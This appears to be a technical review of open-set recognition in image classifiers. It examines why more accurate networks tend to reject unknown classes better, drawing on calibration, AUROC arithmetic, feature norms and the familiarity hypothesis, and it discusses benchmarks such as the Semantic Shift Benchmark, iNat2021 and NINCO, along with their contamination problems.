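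Pre-training affected rejection even when accuracy hardly differed. The vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k without labels was about as accurate as the one that stopped early, but its AUROC was 7.6 points lower with MSP and 4.3 points lower with Mahalanobis distance. The labels may have helped because ImageNet-21k contains many everyday animals and vehicles, so pre-training had probably already covered the CIFAR-10 classes.

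Fort and colleagues found that accuracy and detection also rose together outside images. They trained a classifier on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. Replacing an older network with a pre-trained transformer raised accuracy from 85.9% to 89.8%. The AUROC rose from 65.8% to 73.5% with MSP and from 64.8% to 77.5% with Mahalanobis distance. These gains in detection are large compared with the 4-point gain in accuracy, and pre-training probably contributed to them in ways that accuracy does not measure.

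In OOD detection, Wang and colleagues found that more accurate models detected unfamiliar inputs better on small datasets, but that accuracy and detection were inversely correlated on large ones.

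## Why a better classifier might reject better

Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations for the correlation between accuracy and rejection. One is that more accurate classifiers have more trustworthy confidence. The other is that training gives images of known classes longer feature vectors than images of unknown classes. A third, purely arithmetical explanation is that AUROC compares known images with unknown ones, so it can rise just because the classifier mislabels fewer known images.

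### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the moth photographs it labels with 80% confidence, for example, it should get 80% right. If ŷ is the predicted class and y the true one, this means

P(ŷ = y | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

The argument of Vaze and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Most networks learn by minimising a proper scoring rule, a loss whose average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy, −log p_y, is one.
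2. With unlimited data, the classifier that minimises such a loss is perfectly calibrated.
3. A classifier with a lower test error is probably closer to this ideal, so its confidence should be better calibrated.
4. Low confidence then signals a likely error. Since every label is wrong for an unknown class, confidence should be low there too.

To check the second step, suppose that 70% of the known moths with a certain appearance belong to species A and 30% to species B. If the classifier gives A a probability of q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7.

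The fourth step does not follow from the others, because the loss and the definition of calibration are both averages over images of known classes. You could raise the classifier's confidence to 100% on every unknown image without changing either. The theorem of Hein and colleagues describes a similar case, in which a ReLU network, however accurate, becomes almost certain of its answer far from the training data.

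Calibration can even require high confidence on an image from an unknown class. The classifier estimates the probability of each class *given that* the image belongs to a known class. For example, viceroy butterflies look like monarchs. If monarchs are a known class and viceroys are not, almost any known-class image that looks like a viceroy will show a monarch, so a calibrated classifier should label a viceroy "monarch" with high confidence.

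Calibration also differs from ranking, which AUROC measures. A classifier that gives every image 80% confidence and gets 80% of known images right is calibrated, but all its scores tie, so its AUROC is 50%. Squaring every confidence of a calibrated classifier would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

The TinyImageNet results do not fit the calibration argument well either. With label smoothing at 0.9, the training target for the correct class was only 0.145, while the networks classified 84% of known images correctly. If their confidence was close to that target, they were badly calibrated, yet label smoothing raised AUROC by 4.6 points. The maximum logit also often ranks images better than MSP, even though calibration does not apply to it because it is not a probability.

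The argument does work for unknown images that resemble ambiguous known ones. If a moth of an unknown species looks halfway between species A and B, and the known moths that look like this are divided between the two, a calibrated classifier will split its probability between them. For other unknown moths, calibration gives no reason to expect low confidence.

### The arithmetic of AUROC

The probability that AUROC measures can be split according to whether the classifier labels the known image correctly. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on known images. Let A_c be the probability that a correctly labelled known image outscores an unknown one, and A_w the same probability for a mislabelled known image. A random known image is correctly labelled with probability a, so

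AUROC = a · A_c + (1 − a) · A_w

Suppose A_c is 0.90 and A_w is 0.50. At an accuracy of 0.80, the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. At an accuracy of 0.90, it is 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. The AUROC rises by four points even though the classifier is no better at separating either correctly classified or misclassified known images from unknown ones. In general, each point of accuracy adds A_c − A_w points of AUROC, which is 0.4 here.

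This gain still helps the ecologist, even though the system is no better at recognising unfamiliar species. Fewer known moths get the low scores typical of misclassified images, so the system wrongly rejects fewer of them at the same threshold.

The size of the effect depends on the rejection score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. The unfamiliar images ranged from new object classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the scores. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, and GRAM uses statistics of the activations in layers throughout the network.

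| Score | Correctly labelled known images | Mislabelled known images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 23.0 |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 5.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 0.0 |

If these figures stayed fixed, an extra point of accuracy would add 0.23 points of AUROC with MSP, 0.05 with KNN and nothing with GRAM. Part of the correlation between accuracy and rejection therefore comes from using a score that also drops when the classifier makes a mistake. Such scores are common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that every detector tested on CIFAR-10 was much better at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified known images than from misclassified ones.

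Splitting the known images this way also shows where the maximum logit's advantage over MSP comes from. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 hand-checked images from 637 classes outside the standard ImageNet thousand and tested 13 networks on them. The maximum logit averaged an AUROC of 80.5%, against 79.8% for MSP. It ranked the unknown images almost exactly as MSP did and the correctly classified known images slightly lower, so the whole gain came from ranking misclassified known images higher. When misclassified known images were counted as ones to reject, MSP was ahead by 86.9% to 84.1%.

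The same split works for the TinyImageNet experiment. The area under the OSCR curve counts only correctly labelled known images, so it equals a · A_c, and dividing it by the accuracy a gives A_c. Subtracting that area from the AUROC and dividing the result by the error rate gives A_w. Both values are approximate because the published figures are averages over five class splits.

| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC, correctly labelled | AUROC, mislabelled |
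|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% | 80% | 49% |
| 100 epochs, maximum logit | 64.3% | 69.6% | 79% | 53% |
| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% | 83% | 47% |
| 600 epochs, RandAugment, warmup | 82.5% | 78.4% | 85% | 46% |
| Label smoothing added | 84.2% | 83.0% | 88% | 55% |

In every row, the scores barely distinguish mislabelled known images from unknown ones. The first two rows also match the finding on ImageNet-OOD, since switching to the maximum logit helped only with mislabelled images.

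From the second row to the fourth, AUROC rose by 8.8 points. The accuracy gain alone would have raised it by 4.7 points with the two partial AUROCs held at their starting values, or by 7.1 with them held at their final values. It therefore accounts for between about half and four-fifths of the improvement. The rest came from better separation of correctly labelled images, whose AUROC rose from 79% to 85%. Label smoothing, by contrast, added 4.6 points to AUROC, of which its 1.7-point accuracy gain explains at most 0.7. The rest came from ranking both correctly and incorrectly labelled known images higher relative to unknown ones.

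The arithmetic effect of higher accuracy explains less of the CIFAR10 training run, where accuracy rose from 77.4% to 95.4% and AUROC from 79.7% to 91.3%. For accuracy alone to produce that rise, the AUROC would have to be 94% for correctly labelled images and 30% for mislabelled ones. The network would then usually score mislabelled known images below unknown ones, which seems unlikely given that the AUROC for mislabelled images was near 50% on TinyImageNet. Accuracy alone also cannot explain why Fort and colleagues got different AUROCs from networks with similar accuracy but different pre-training.

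In Krumpl and colleagues' experiments, the AUROCs for correctly labelled and mislabelled images had a correlation of 0.87. Training evidently changes the features in a way that affects both kinds of image.

### Longer feature vectors for known classes

Vaze and colleagues looked for that change in the length of the feature vector, also called the feature norm. They trained a network without the offsets b_c, so each logit is simply z_k = w_k · F(x). For an image of class c, the cross-entropy loss is then

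L = −z_c + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose the feature vector grows longer without changing direction. Every logit grows in proportion, and the loss initially changes at the rate

Σ_k p_k z_k − z_c

The sum is an average of the logits, weighted by their softmax probabilities. A longer feature vector lowers the loss if the correct logit is above this average, as it always is when the classifier is right, and a shorter one lowers the loss if the correct logit is below it.

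For an image with logits (2, 0), the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct, and doubling the length of the feature vector lowers it to 0.02. If the second class is correct, the loss is 2.13. Doubling the length raises it to 4.02, and halving the length lowers it to 1.31.

Since a network eventually gets most of its training images right, their feature vectors keep growing. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, work out how long is long enough. If the correct logit exceeds every other by at least g, its softmax probability with K classes is at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−g)). This is above 1 − ε whenever

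g > log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(K − 1)

A gap of 6.2 is enough for 99% confidence with six classes. The gap equals the feature norm multiplied by the gap that a feature vector of length 1 would give in the same direction. If that unit-length gap is 0.5, a norm of 12.4 is enough. The network could also widen the gap by lengthening the weight vectors w_k, but weight decay keeps those short, so much of the growth has to come from the features.

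Vaze and colleagues tracked the norm, or length, of feature vectors during training on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of known and unknown classes started with feature vectors of similar length, but those of the known classes grew much more as training went on. The norm alone worked well as a rejection score, even though it doesn't indicate which class the image resembles. Wang and colleagues projected features into two dimensions and also found longer feature vectors for known classes, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of bird species.

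The loss explains why features of known classes grow, but not why those of unknown classes stay short. Vaze and colleagues point out that ambiguous training images end up with shorter features, and suggest that the network responds to unknown images as if they were ambiguous. A stronger classifier would then lengthen the features of clear images of known classes more than those of unknown images. This fits the measurements, but training doesn't guarantee it because the loss contains no term for unknown images.

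A theorem in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit. It concerns neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the features of each class converge to a single point and the class centres spread out evenly. The classifier has spare outputs for classes with no training images, and every feature vector is fixed at length 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the effect of feature norms. With binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, the spare outputs all end up with the same weight vector, at right angles to those of the known classes. As the loss approaches its minimum, their offsets push their logits towards minus infinity, so no image, known or unknown, can trigger a spare output.

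Some training methods change feature norms, which gives a more direct test of whether the norms matter. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly mixed labels, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this reduces the largest activations. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the maximum logit's average AUROC for detecting six unfamiliar datasets from 94.4% to 86.6%. On four standard OSR benchmarks, which test the detection of new classes, the average barely changed, from 90.3% without Mixup to 90.7% with it.

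Training a network to give outlier images small feature norms can harm its recognition of known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained networks with Outlier Exposure and with the objectosphere loss, both of which tend to reduce the norms of outliers. When the outliers looked like some of the known classes, training reduced the norms of those classes too, which the paper calls magnitude collapse. In one test, the known classes were digits and the outliers included characters that resembled 1 and 9. Depending on the rejection score, these networks accepted and correctly labelled between 58% and 89% of the 1s, compared with more than 96.7% of the digits other than 1 and 9.

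Giving the outliers their own class avoided the collapse. Cross-entropy then rewards confident predictions for outliers as well, and confident predictions need long features. Outliers and unknown images still had shorter features than known images, which van den Bergh and colleagues found surprising.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that unknown images have short feature vectors because they lack features the network has learned to expect. In their view, the maximum logit works mainly because of this absence, not because the network detects anything new in the images.

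Each number in a feature vector measures how strongly the network responds to some pattern. Suppose that swept-back wings, a thick body and a striped abdomen each add 2 to the logit for "hawkmoth". A typical hawkmoth has all three and scores 6. An unknown moth with only the thick body scores 2, so a threshold of 4 rejects it. Its antennae may be very unusual, but they don't affect the score if the network never learned a feature for antennae.

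Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four as unknowns. Images of known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, and images of unknown classes had about 6. Unknown images had fewer active features at all but the lowest thresholds.

Wang and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements fit this account. In a CIFAR-10 network, the largest activations were much the same for new and known classes in the early layers and differed only in later ones. New object classes share edges and textures with the known ones, so they have the early features but lack the more specific features that come later.

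A low count of active features could still depend more on the background than on the object. To check this, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight known classes, including birds, dogs and trains, with extra training images from ImageNet. Seven other classes, including cats, cars and sofas, served as unknowns and supplied 857 test images.

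For each image of a known class, they made a copy in which only the object was blurred. If a feature's activation changed, the feature depended at least partly on the object. They then sorted the features for each class into four types, according to the effect of blurring and the sign of the feature's weight in the class's logit:

| | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Blurring lowers the activation** | Positive presence | Negative presence |
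| **Blurring raises the activation** | Positive absence | Negative absence |

For the class "bird", a feature that responds to beaks would probably be a positive presence feature. A negative absence feature becomes active when something expected is missing, and lowers the logit for the class. If the hypothesis is right, unknown objects should have low logits mainly because of these two types. If the network instead rejected objects because they had an unfamiliar extra part, negative presence features should lower the logit.

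Dietterich and Guyer compared each feature's contribution to the top logit of an unknown image with its average contribution for known images of that class. For the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, the shortfall was:

- 6.23 from positive presence features
- 1.11 from negative absence features
- 0.13 from negative presence features
- 0.05 from positive absence features.

This image is an extreme case, but the full set of 857 unknown images gave a similar result. Positive presence features accounted for almost all of the variation in the score, and negative presence features for almost none.

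The PASCAL classifier was poor at rejecting unknown classes, with an AUROC of 67%, so the result may not hold for the much better networks whose success the hypothesis is supposed to explain. The blurring also left the object's outline in place, so the method could have missed features that respond to shape.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each one.

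**The maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance.** Mahalanobis distance weights the features the same way for every class, whereas each logit can give more weight to the features that matter for its own class. The maximum logit had much higher AUROCs. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the last two rows use the easy and hard unknown classes from Vaze and colleagues.

| Known classes | Maximum logit | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
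|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 classes) | 88.3% | 87.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (10 classes) | 75.7% | 72.6% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette (6 classes) | 81.4% | 78.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, easy unknowns | 81.8% | 78.5% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 73.2% | 71.8% | 51.5% |

This advantage does not always hold. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP in Fort and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because broad pre-training had given their networks features for the unknown objects. The prediction seems most reliable for networks trained only on the known classes.

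**Hiding a known object should make it look unknown.** The PASCAL classifier had an AUROC of 67% with normal images. When the objects were blurred in the known images only, it fell to 54%, close to chance. This agrees with the hypothesis but doesn't distinguish it from other explanations, because almost any account of rejection would predict lower scores for an object that is hard to see. The ecologist's classifier may therefore reject a known moth as a new species if a leaf hides half of it.

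**Training on additional classes should help.** Telling more classes apart requires more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as unknown, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the score was the maximum logit over only the ten known classes. The extra classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. Classification accuracy should also improve, but they report only the AUROC.

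The extra classes made many features more specialised. After ordinary training, most features were active (above the 60th percentile of all activations) on 30–50% of known images, and none were active on fewer than 20%. After training with the extra classes, many more features were rarely active, including five active on at most 2% of the images. Unknown images still activated fewer features than known ones.

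Mahalanobis distance remained weak, at 58.8%, even with the 80 extra classes. It may have done better in the experiments of Fort and colleagues because the model there had features for a wider range of objects. If so, 80 classes of small images were not enough to produce such features.

This third result offers the most plausible link between accuracy and rejection. To classify more accurately, a network often needs features that are more specific to each class, and an unknown object is less likely to have them. But the link weakens when the known classes are so different that a few crude features can separate them.

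### Unknown objects with familiar features

If rejection depends on missing features, the system will accept an unknown object that has enough of the familiar ones. This happened in the PASCAL experiment. For the unknown images with the highest maximum logits, the positive presence features contributed more to the logit than they did for an average image of the known class. No threshold can reject such images without also rejecting many ordinary images of known classes.

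Deliberate changes to an image can also produce familiar features. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) shows that someone with access to a network can alter an unknown input so that the network scores it as familiar.

A classifier can also fail to reject a new object that looks nothing like the known classes. If a known moth and a new one appear in the same photograph, the known moth supplies all the familiar features and the whole photograph gets a high score. Dietterich and Guyer suggest first locating each object in the image and then scoring the objects separately. This works only if the detector also finds kinds of objects it was never trained on.

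## What counts as a new class

We can judge whether a classifier was right to reject an image only after deciding whether the image shows a new class. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier with two training classes, the Labrador and the British Shorthair. Suppose it then receives photographs of a poodle and a Sphynx cat. If the labels stand for breeds, both animals belong to new classes and the classifier should reject them. If the labels stand for the species, dog and cat, it should accept both. The training images are the same in either case, so the classifier cannot learn from them which answer is right.

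Labradors and British Shorthairs differ in species, breed, size and coat, and probably also in where people photograph them. Any of these differences would separate the two training classes. Vaze and colleagues call these differences axes of variation, as opposed to features such as pose and lighting, which can vary without changing the label. As classes are added, fewer differences are enough to separate them all. To tell 100 bird species apart, a classifier has to use features that vary from species to species and can rely much less on size or background alone.

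The wording of a label can also be ambiguous. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of action recognition, gives the example of the thylacine, a marsupial also called the Tasmanian tiger. Whether a classifier of zoo animals should count a thylacine as a tiger or as a new class depends on how finely the labels divide the animals.

### Semantic and covariate shift

Semantic shift changes which classes appear, while covariate shift changes how images look without changing their class. Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as the arrival of labels that had probability zero in training, and covariate shift as a change in the image distribution P(x) while P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given image, stays fixed.

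Wang and colleagues distinguish an image's semantic attributes, which determine its class, from its covariate attributes, which can vary within a class. For a system that learned to recognise cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift.

The labels determine which attributes are semantic. Coat type is semantic for a classifier of dog breeds but covariate for one that separates dogs from cats. Yang and colleagues give a similar example in which the known classes are dogs and vehicles. The classifier might equally be separating animals from vehicles, in which case a cat would be an unusual animal rather than a new class.

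A high AUROC on a small benchmark doesn't establish that a network is detecting new classes. In CIFAR+10, the known classes are aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and the unknown ones include bees and porcupines. A network might reject a porcupine because it is a new kind of object, or because the picture contains leaves and spines where the training pictures had sky and smooth metal.

Yang and colleagues found that rejection scores depend strongly on appearance. They compared drawings of ImageNet's known classes with photographs of unknown classes from their own dataset, ImageNet-OOD. A good detector of new classes would rank the drawings as more familiar than the photographs. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 41.0% and MSP 46.4%, so both ranked the drawing as less familiar more often than not. A score based on distance to the nearest training images did worse, at 26.3%.

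They also applied several detectors to untrained networks with random weights. Photographs of new classes scored about the same as photographs of known ones, as they should, since the networks had learned no classes. But the detectors still tended to flag blurred photographs as unfamiliar and to treat noisy ones as familiar.

This sensitivity can make a method look better at finding new classes than it is. On unknown photographs from OpenImage-O, a dataset from outside ImageNet, the maximum logit beat MSP by 3.3 points. On ImageNet-OOD, whose photographs come from the same collection as the known ones, its lead was 0.7 points. ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, led MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O and had no lead on ImageNet-OOD. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore takes both its known and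 its unknown classes from ImageNet.

### Openness as a measure of difficulty

Scheirer and colleagues' 2013 paper introduced openness, a measure of difficulty that depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes. A test with 1,000 known classes has an openness of 0.29 if there are 1,000 unknown classes and 0.70 if there are 10,000.

Vaze and colleagues ran this comparison on ImageNet, drawing the unknown classes at random. Increasing the number of unknown classes tenfold lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. When they instead kept the number at 1,000 and chose classes closer in meaning to the known ones, the AUROC fell by 5 to 6 points, although openness stayed at 0.29.

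Drawing more unknown classes from the same pool hardly changes the typical unknown image, so it has little effect on AUROC, but choosing classes similar to the known ones changes the typical image a great deal.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to control how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. In a 2022 workshop paper, *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, Vaze, Han and colleagues point out that for a model trained on cats and dogs, "unseen" images could mean birds or random noise. The benchmark has four parts, each with its own way of grading the unknown classes.

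- **ImageNet.** WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, places "elephant" below "placental", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. For each candidate class, Vaze and colleagues add up its distances to all 1,000 known classes. They then sort the candidates by this total and choose 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard ones.
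- **Birds.** In the CUB dataset of 200 species, each photograph comes with labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species therefore has a list of numbers recording how often each attribute appears. The cosine between two lists gives the similarity of two species, and an unknown species is as hard as its similarity to the *closest* known one.
- **Aircraft.** Labels in FGVC-Aircraft have three levels: manufacturer, family and variant. An easy unknown comes from a manufacturer with no known aircraft. A medium one shares a manufacturer with a known aircraft but belongs to a different family, and a hard one is a new variant within a known family, as the A330-300 would be if only the A330-200 were known.
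- **Cars.** Names in Stanford Cars give the make, model, type and year. An easy unknown shares only its make with a known car, while the hardest ones differ from a known car only in the year.

The bird measure compares species by the cosine between their attribute frequencies. In an example with only two attributes, one species has a hooked bill in 90% of its photographs and a yellow breast in 10%, and another has them in 80% and 20%. The cosine between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) is 0.99, so the species are very similar. A third species with frequencies (0.1, 0.9) has a cosine of only 0.22 with the first. Vaze and colleagues tried a million random choices of 100 known species and kept the one that left the hardest unknown species.

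The experiments on birds, cars and aircraft started from a network trained without labels on photographs of places. A network trained on ImageNet, the usual starting point, would already have seen some of the unknown classes.

The table compares a plain classifier that uses the maximum logit (MLS) with ARPL, the reciprocal-point method, after similar training improvements. Each cell gives the percentage for easy unknowns, then for hard ones. "Hard" includes the medium classes, so the bird figure is higher than the 76.3% for the most similar species alone. The AUROCs for cars come from a rerun by Wang and colleagues, whose bird and aircraft results are within 0.3 points of the originals.

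| Dataset | Known classes | MLS, AUROC | ARPL, AUROC | MLS, OSCR | ARPL, OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 79.8 / 73.1 | 76.0 / 69.6 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 90.7 / 82.3 | 87.0 / 77.7 | 86.8 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 74.9 |
| Cars | 98 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 92.2 / 81.1 | 92.8 / 82.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.7 / 72.8 | 79.3 / 74.0 | 67.0 / 63.4 | 66.3 / 63.0 |

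Vaze and colleagues conclude that the plain classifier and ARPL perform comparably. But the plain classifier leads by about four points or more on birds and aircraft, and ARPL is slightly ahead on cars. Accuracy on known classes doesn't explain the gap on birds, where the plain classifier labelled 86.2% of known images correctly and ARPL 85.9%.

With harder unknowns, the plain classifier scores 6 points lower on ImageNet, 8 on aircraft, 9 on birds and 12 on cars. The drop on cars is striking because the classifier was 97.1% accurate on the known cars. But a manufacturer may change very little between two model years, and if two cars look the same, no classifier can accept one and reject the other. Vaze and colleagues call the car splits the most troublesome to define, because the names do not always reflect how similar the cars look.

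Results on the benchmark can still improve. *SmoothOperator* gives each training image its own amount of label smoothing, with less for images that lie close to a competing class. It reports gains of up to 4.7% in AUROC, OSCR and accuracy over the methods it modifies.

### New species at seven distances

The bird, car and aircraft datasets are too small to train a large network from scratch. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) by using iNat2021, which has about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. Both sets were trained from scratch, so the networks could not have learned about the unknown species through pre-training.

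Each unknown species is graded by the number of steps up the taxonomic tree to the nearest group that contains a known species. A species at one step belongs to a known genus. At two steps it belongs to a new genus in a known family, at three to a new family in a known order, and at four to a new order of birds or insects. Species at five and six steps are other animals, and those at seven are plants and fungi.

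New species in known genera were the hardest to reject. For these, a single network scored by its maximum logit reached an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Ecologists face this case because an undescribed moth will often belong to a familiar genus. Performance mostly improved with taxonomic distance but dropped again from six steps to seven. Lang and colleagues suggest that this drop occurs because plants often appear in the background of the training photographs and so look familiar to the network.

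At short distances, a new species that closely resembles a known one gets that species' label with high confidence, a problem they call the "familiarity trap". This fits the familiarity hypothesis, because a close relative has most of the features the network learned from the known species. Similarity between old and new classes therefore makes OSR harder, whereas it helps in transfer learning, where a network applies what it has learned to a new task.

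The best rejection score also depended on how far the new class was from the known ones. Lang and colleagues compared the maximum logit with the distance to the nearest training image and with the disagreement among five separately trained networks. The maximum logit did best for classes one to six steps away, and disagreement did best at seven. For new bird species in known genera, the maximum logit averaged over five networks had an AUROC of 70.1%, compared with 67.0% for disagreement and 64.1% for nearest-neighbour distance. A benchmark of very different unknowns could therefore lead the ecologist to choose the wrong score.

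### Finer labels and less hierarchy

Lang and colleagues trained bird networks on coarser labels. The network trained only on genus labels had an AUROC of 76.0% for detecting birds from new genera. The figure was 77.4% for new families with family labels and 73.2% for new orders with order labels. In each case, networks trained on finer labels did better, and those trained on species labels did best. Networks trained on species labels were also more accurate at naming a bird's genus, family or order.

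This matches Dietterich and Guyer's result that extra training classes make features more specialised and improve rejection. However, part of the benefit may come from class balance. The species in iNat2021 have similar numbers of photographs but the families do not, which may have put the networks trained on coarse labels at a disadvantage.

For new species in known genera, Lang and colleagues tried making the network's features *less* informative about taxonomy. Their hierarchy-adversarial training adds classifiers that try to predict the genus, family and higher groups from the same features as the species. The feature-producing part of the network, the encoder, minimises

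L_0 − λ(L_1 + L_2 + … + L_T)

where L_0 is the loss for predicting the species and the other terms are the losses for the coarser groups. The added classifiers learn to predict the groups as well as they can. Because of the minus sign, the encoder learns features that make this difficult while still separating the species. The weight λ rises gradually during training. The hope is that the encoder will then rely on features specific to one species rather than features that a whole genus shares.

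Lang and colleagues compared this with the opposite approach, which trains the encoder to make the coarser groups easy to predict. The table shows results for single networks, where the unknowns are new species from known genera.

| Training | Birds, accuracy | Birds, AUROC | Insects, accuracy | Insects, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 67.4% | 68.0% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| Hierarchy encouraged | 66.6% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 76.6% |
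| Hierarchy discouraged | 67.6% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 76.6% |

Discouraging the hierarchy raised the AUROC by 1.9 points on birds and 1.3 on insects. But encouraging it helped almost as much, which weakens the claim that shared features cause the familiarity trap. Averages over five networks support the claim better, with a bird AUROC of 70.1% using species labels only, 71.1% with the hierarchy encouraged and 72.7% with it discouraged.

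The adversarial method made rejection worse at larger distances. Raising the final value of λ improved rejection of close relatives but lowered accuracy, and raising it too far made rejection worse as well. The method also needs a taxonomy, which many kinds of object other than birds and moths don't have.

### Known objects in the unknown set

A test is also misleading if its "unknown" images show known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet classifiers. After excluding unclear cases, they found known-class objects in 41.6% of the images from SSB's hard ImageNet set and 53.4% of those from its easy set. The share was 38.2% in the benchmark of Galil and colleagues and 26.9% in the unknown classes that Bendale and Boult had used to test OpenMax.

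Some of the errors come from overlapping labels. For example, SSB treats "rainbow lorikeet" as unknown even though "lorikeet" is a known class. Other errors come from objects that appear together in an image, such as a plate next to a table knife. WordNet distance does not prevent either kind. Adding up the distances to all 1,000 known classes may even increase the errors in the easy set, since a class can be far from most known classes and still overlap with one.

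Contamination, where a test image labelled as unknown also contains a known class, penalises good classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. Oranges are a known class, and a strong vision transformer confidently recognised them. The test counted this as an error, but counted a weaker ResNet-50's wrong, low-confidence label as a correct rejection.

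Suppose a detector ranks every truly unknown image below every known one but scores contaminating images like known ones. A contaminating image then ranks below a known test image only half the time. Contamination alone would reduce the AUROC from 100% to 1 − c/2, where c is the share of the unknown set that is contaminating images. That is about 79% for SSB's hard set and 73% for its easy set.

The plain classifier reaches 78.7% on the easy set, which is higher than this supposedly perfect result. The classifier must therefore give many contaminating images lower scores than ordinary known images, perhaps because the known object is small or in the background. A network that recognised those objects better could do worse on the easy set.

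This contamination makes the correlations between accuracy and AUROC on the ImageNet splits less precise, but it probably weakens them rather than creating them. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean test set, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images by eye. Among the models they tested on it, more accurate classifiers still accepted fewer unknown images with MSP, and the relationship was roughly linear. It disappeared when they used the best detector for each model. SSB's hard set is still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, lists both it and NINCO among its test sets.

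### Unknown classes that people can agree on

Even a careful check involves judgements about what a label means. One known ImageNet class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species. Bitterwolf and colleagues decided that a Sumatran orangutan cannot count as unknown, because "orangutan" covers it too. They accept the northern elephant seal as unknown because it is not a sea lion.

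Even clearly defined classes can be hard to reject. The best detector on NINCO was a vision transformer scored by Mahalanobis distance. With a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, a species that detectors often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, recognised 92% of the same fur seals. The photographs therefore contain enough information to make the distinction, but a network can learn the thousand standard labels without learning to make it.

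Yang and colleagues removed doubtful classes from ImageNet-OOD by excluding any class above or below a known one in WordNet, along with pairs that people can hardly tell apart in photographs, such as the viola and the violin. They also excluded every living thing, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and has no link between "herbivore" and "cattle". This makes the test cleaner, but an ecologist can learn little from it about close relatives of known species.

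In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for unknown classes inside ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the thousand classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators examined each of these images using reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They agreed that 655 images showed an identifiable object from outside the known classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous.

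Every tested combination of classifier and detector accepted at least 51% of the 655 unknown images while accepting 95% of the known ones. Both sets of images come from the same collection, so a detector can't use a difference in source to tell them apart. The unknown images are also unusually hard, because each had fooled the people who checked ImageNet's original labels.

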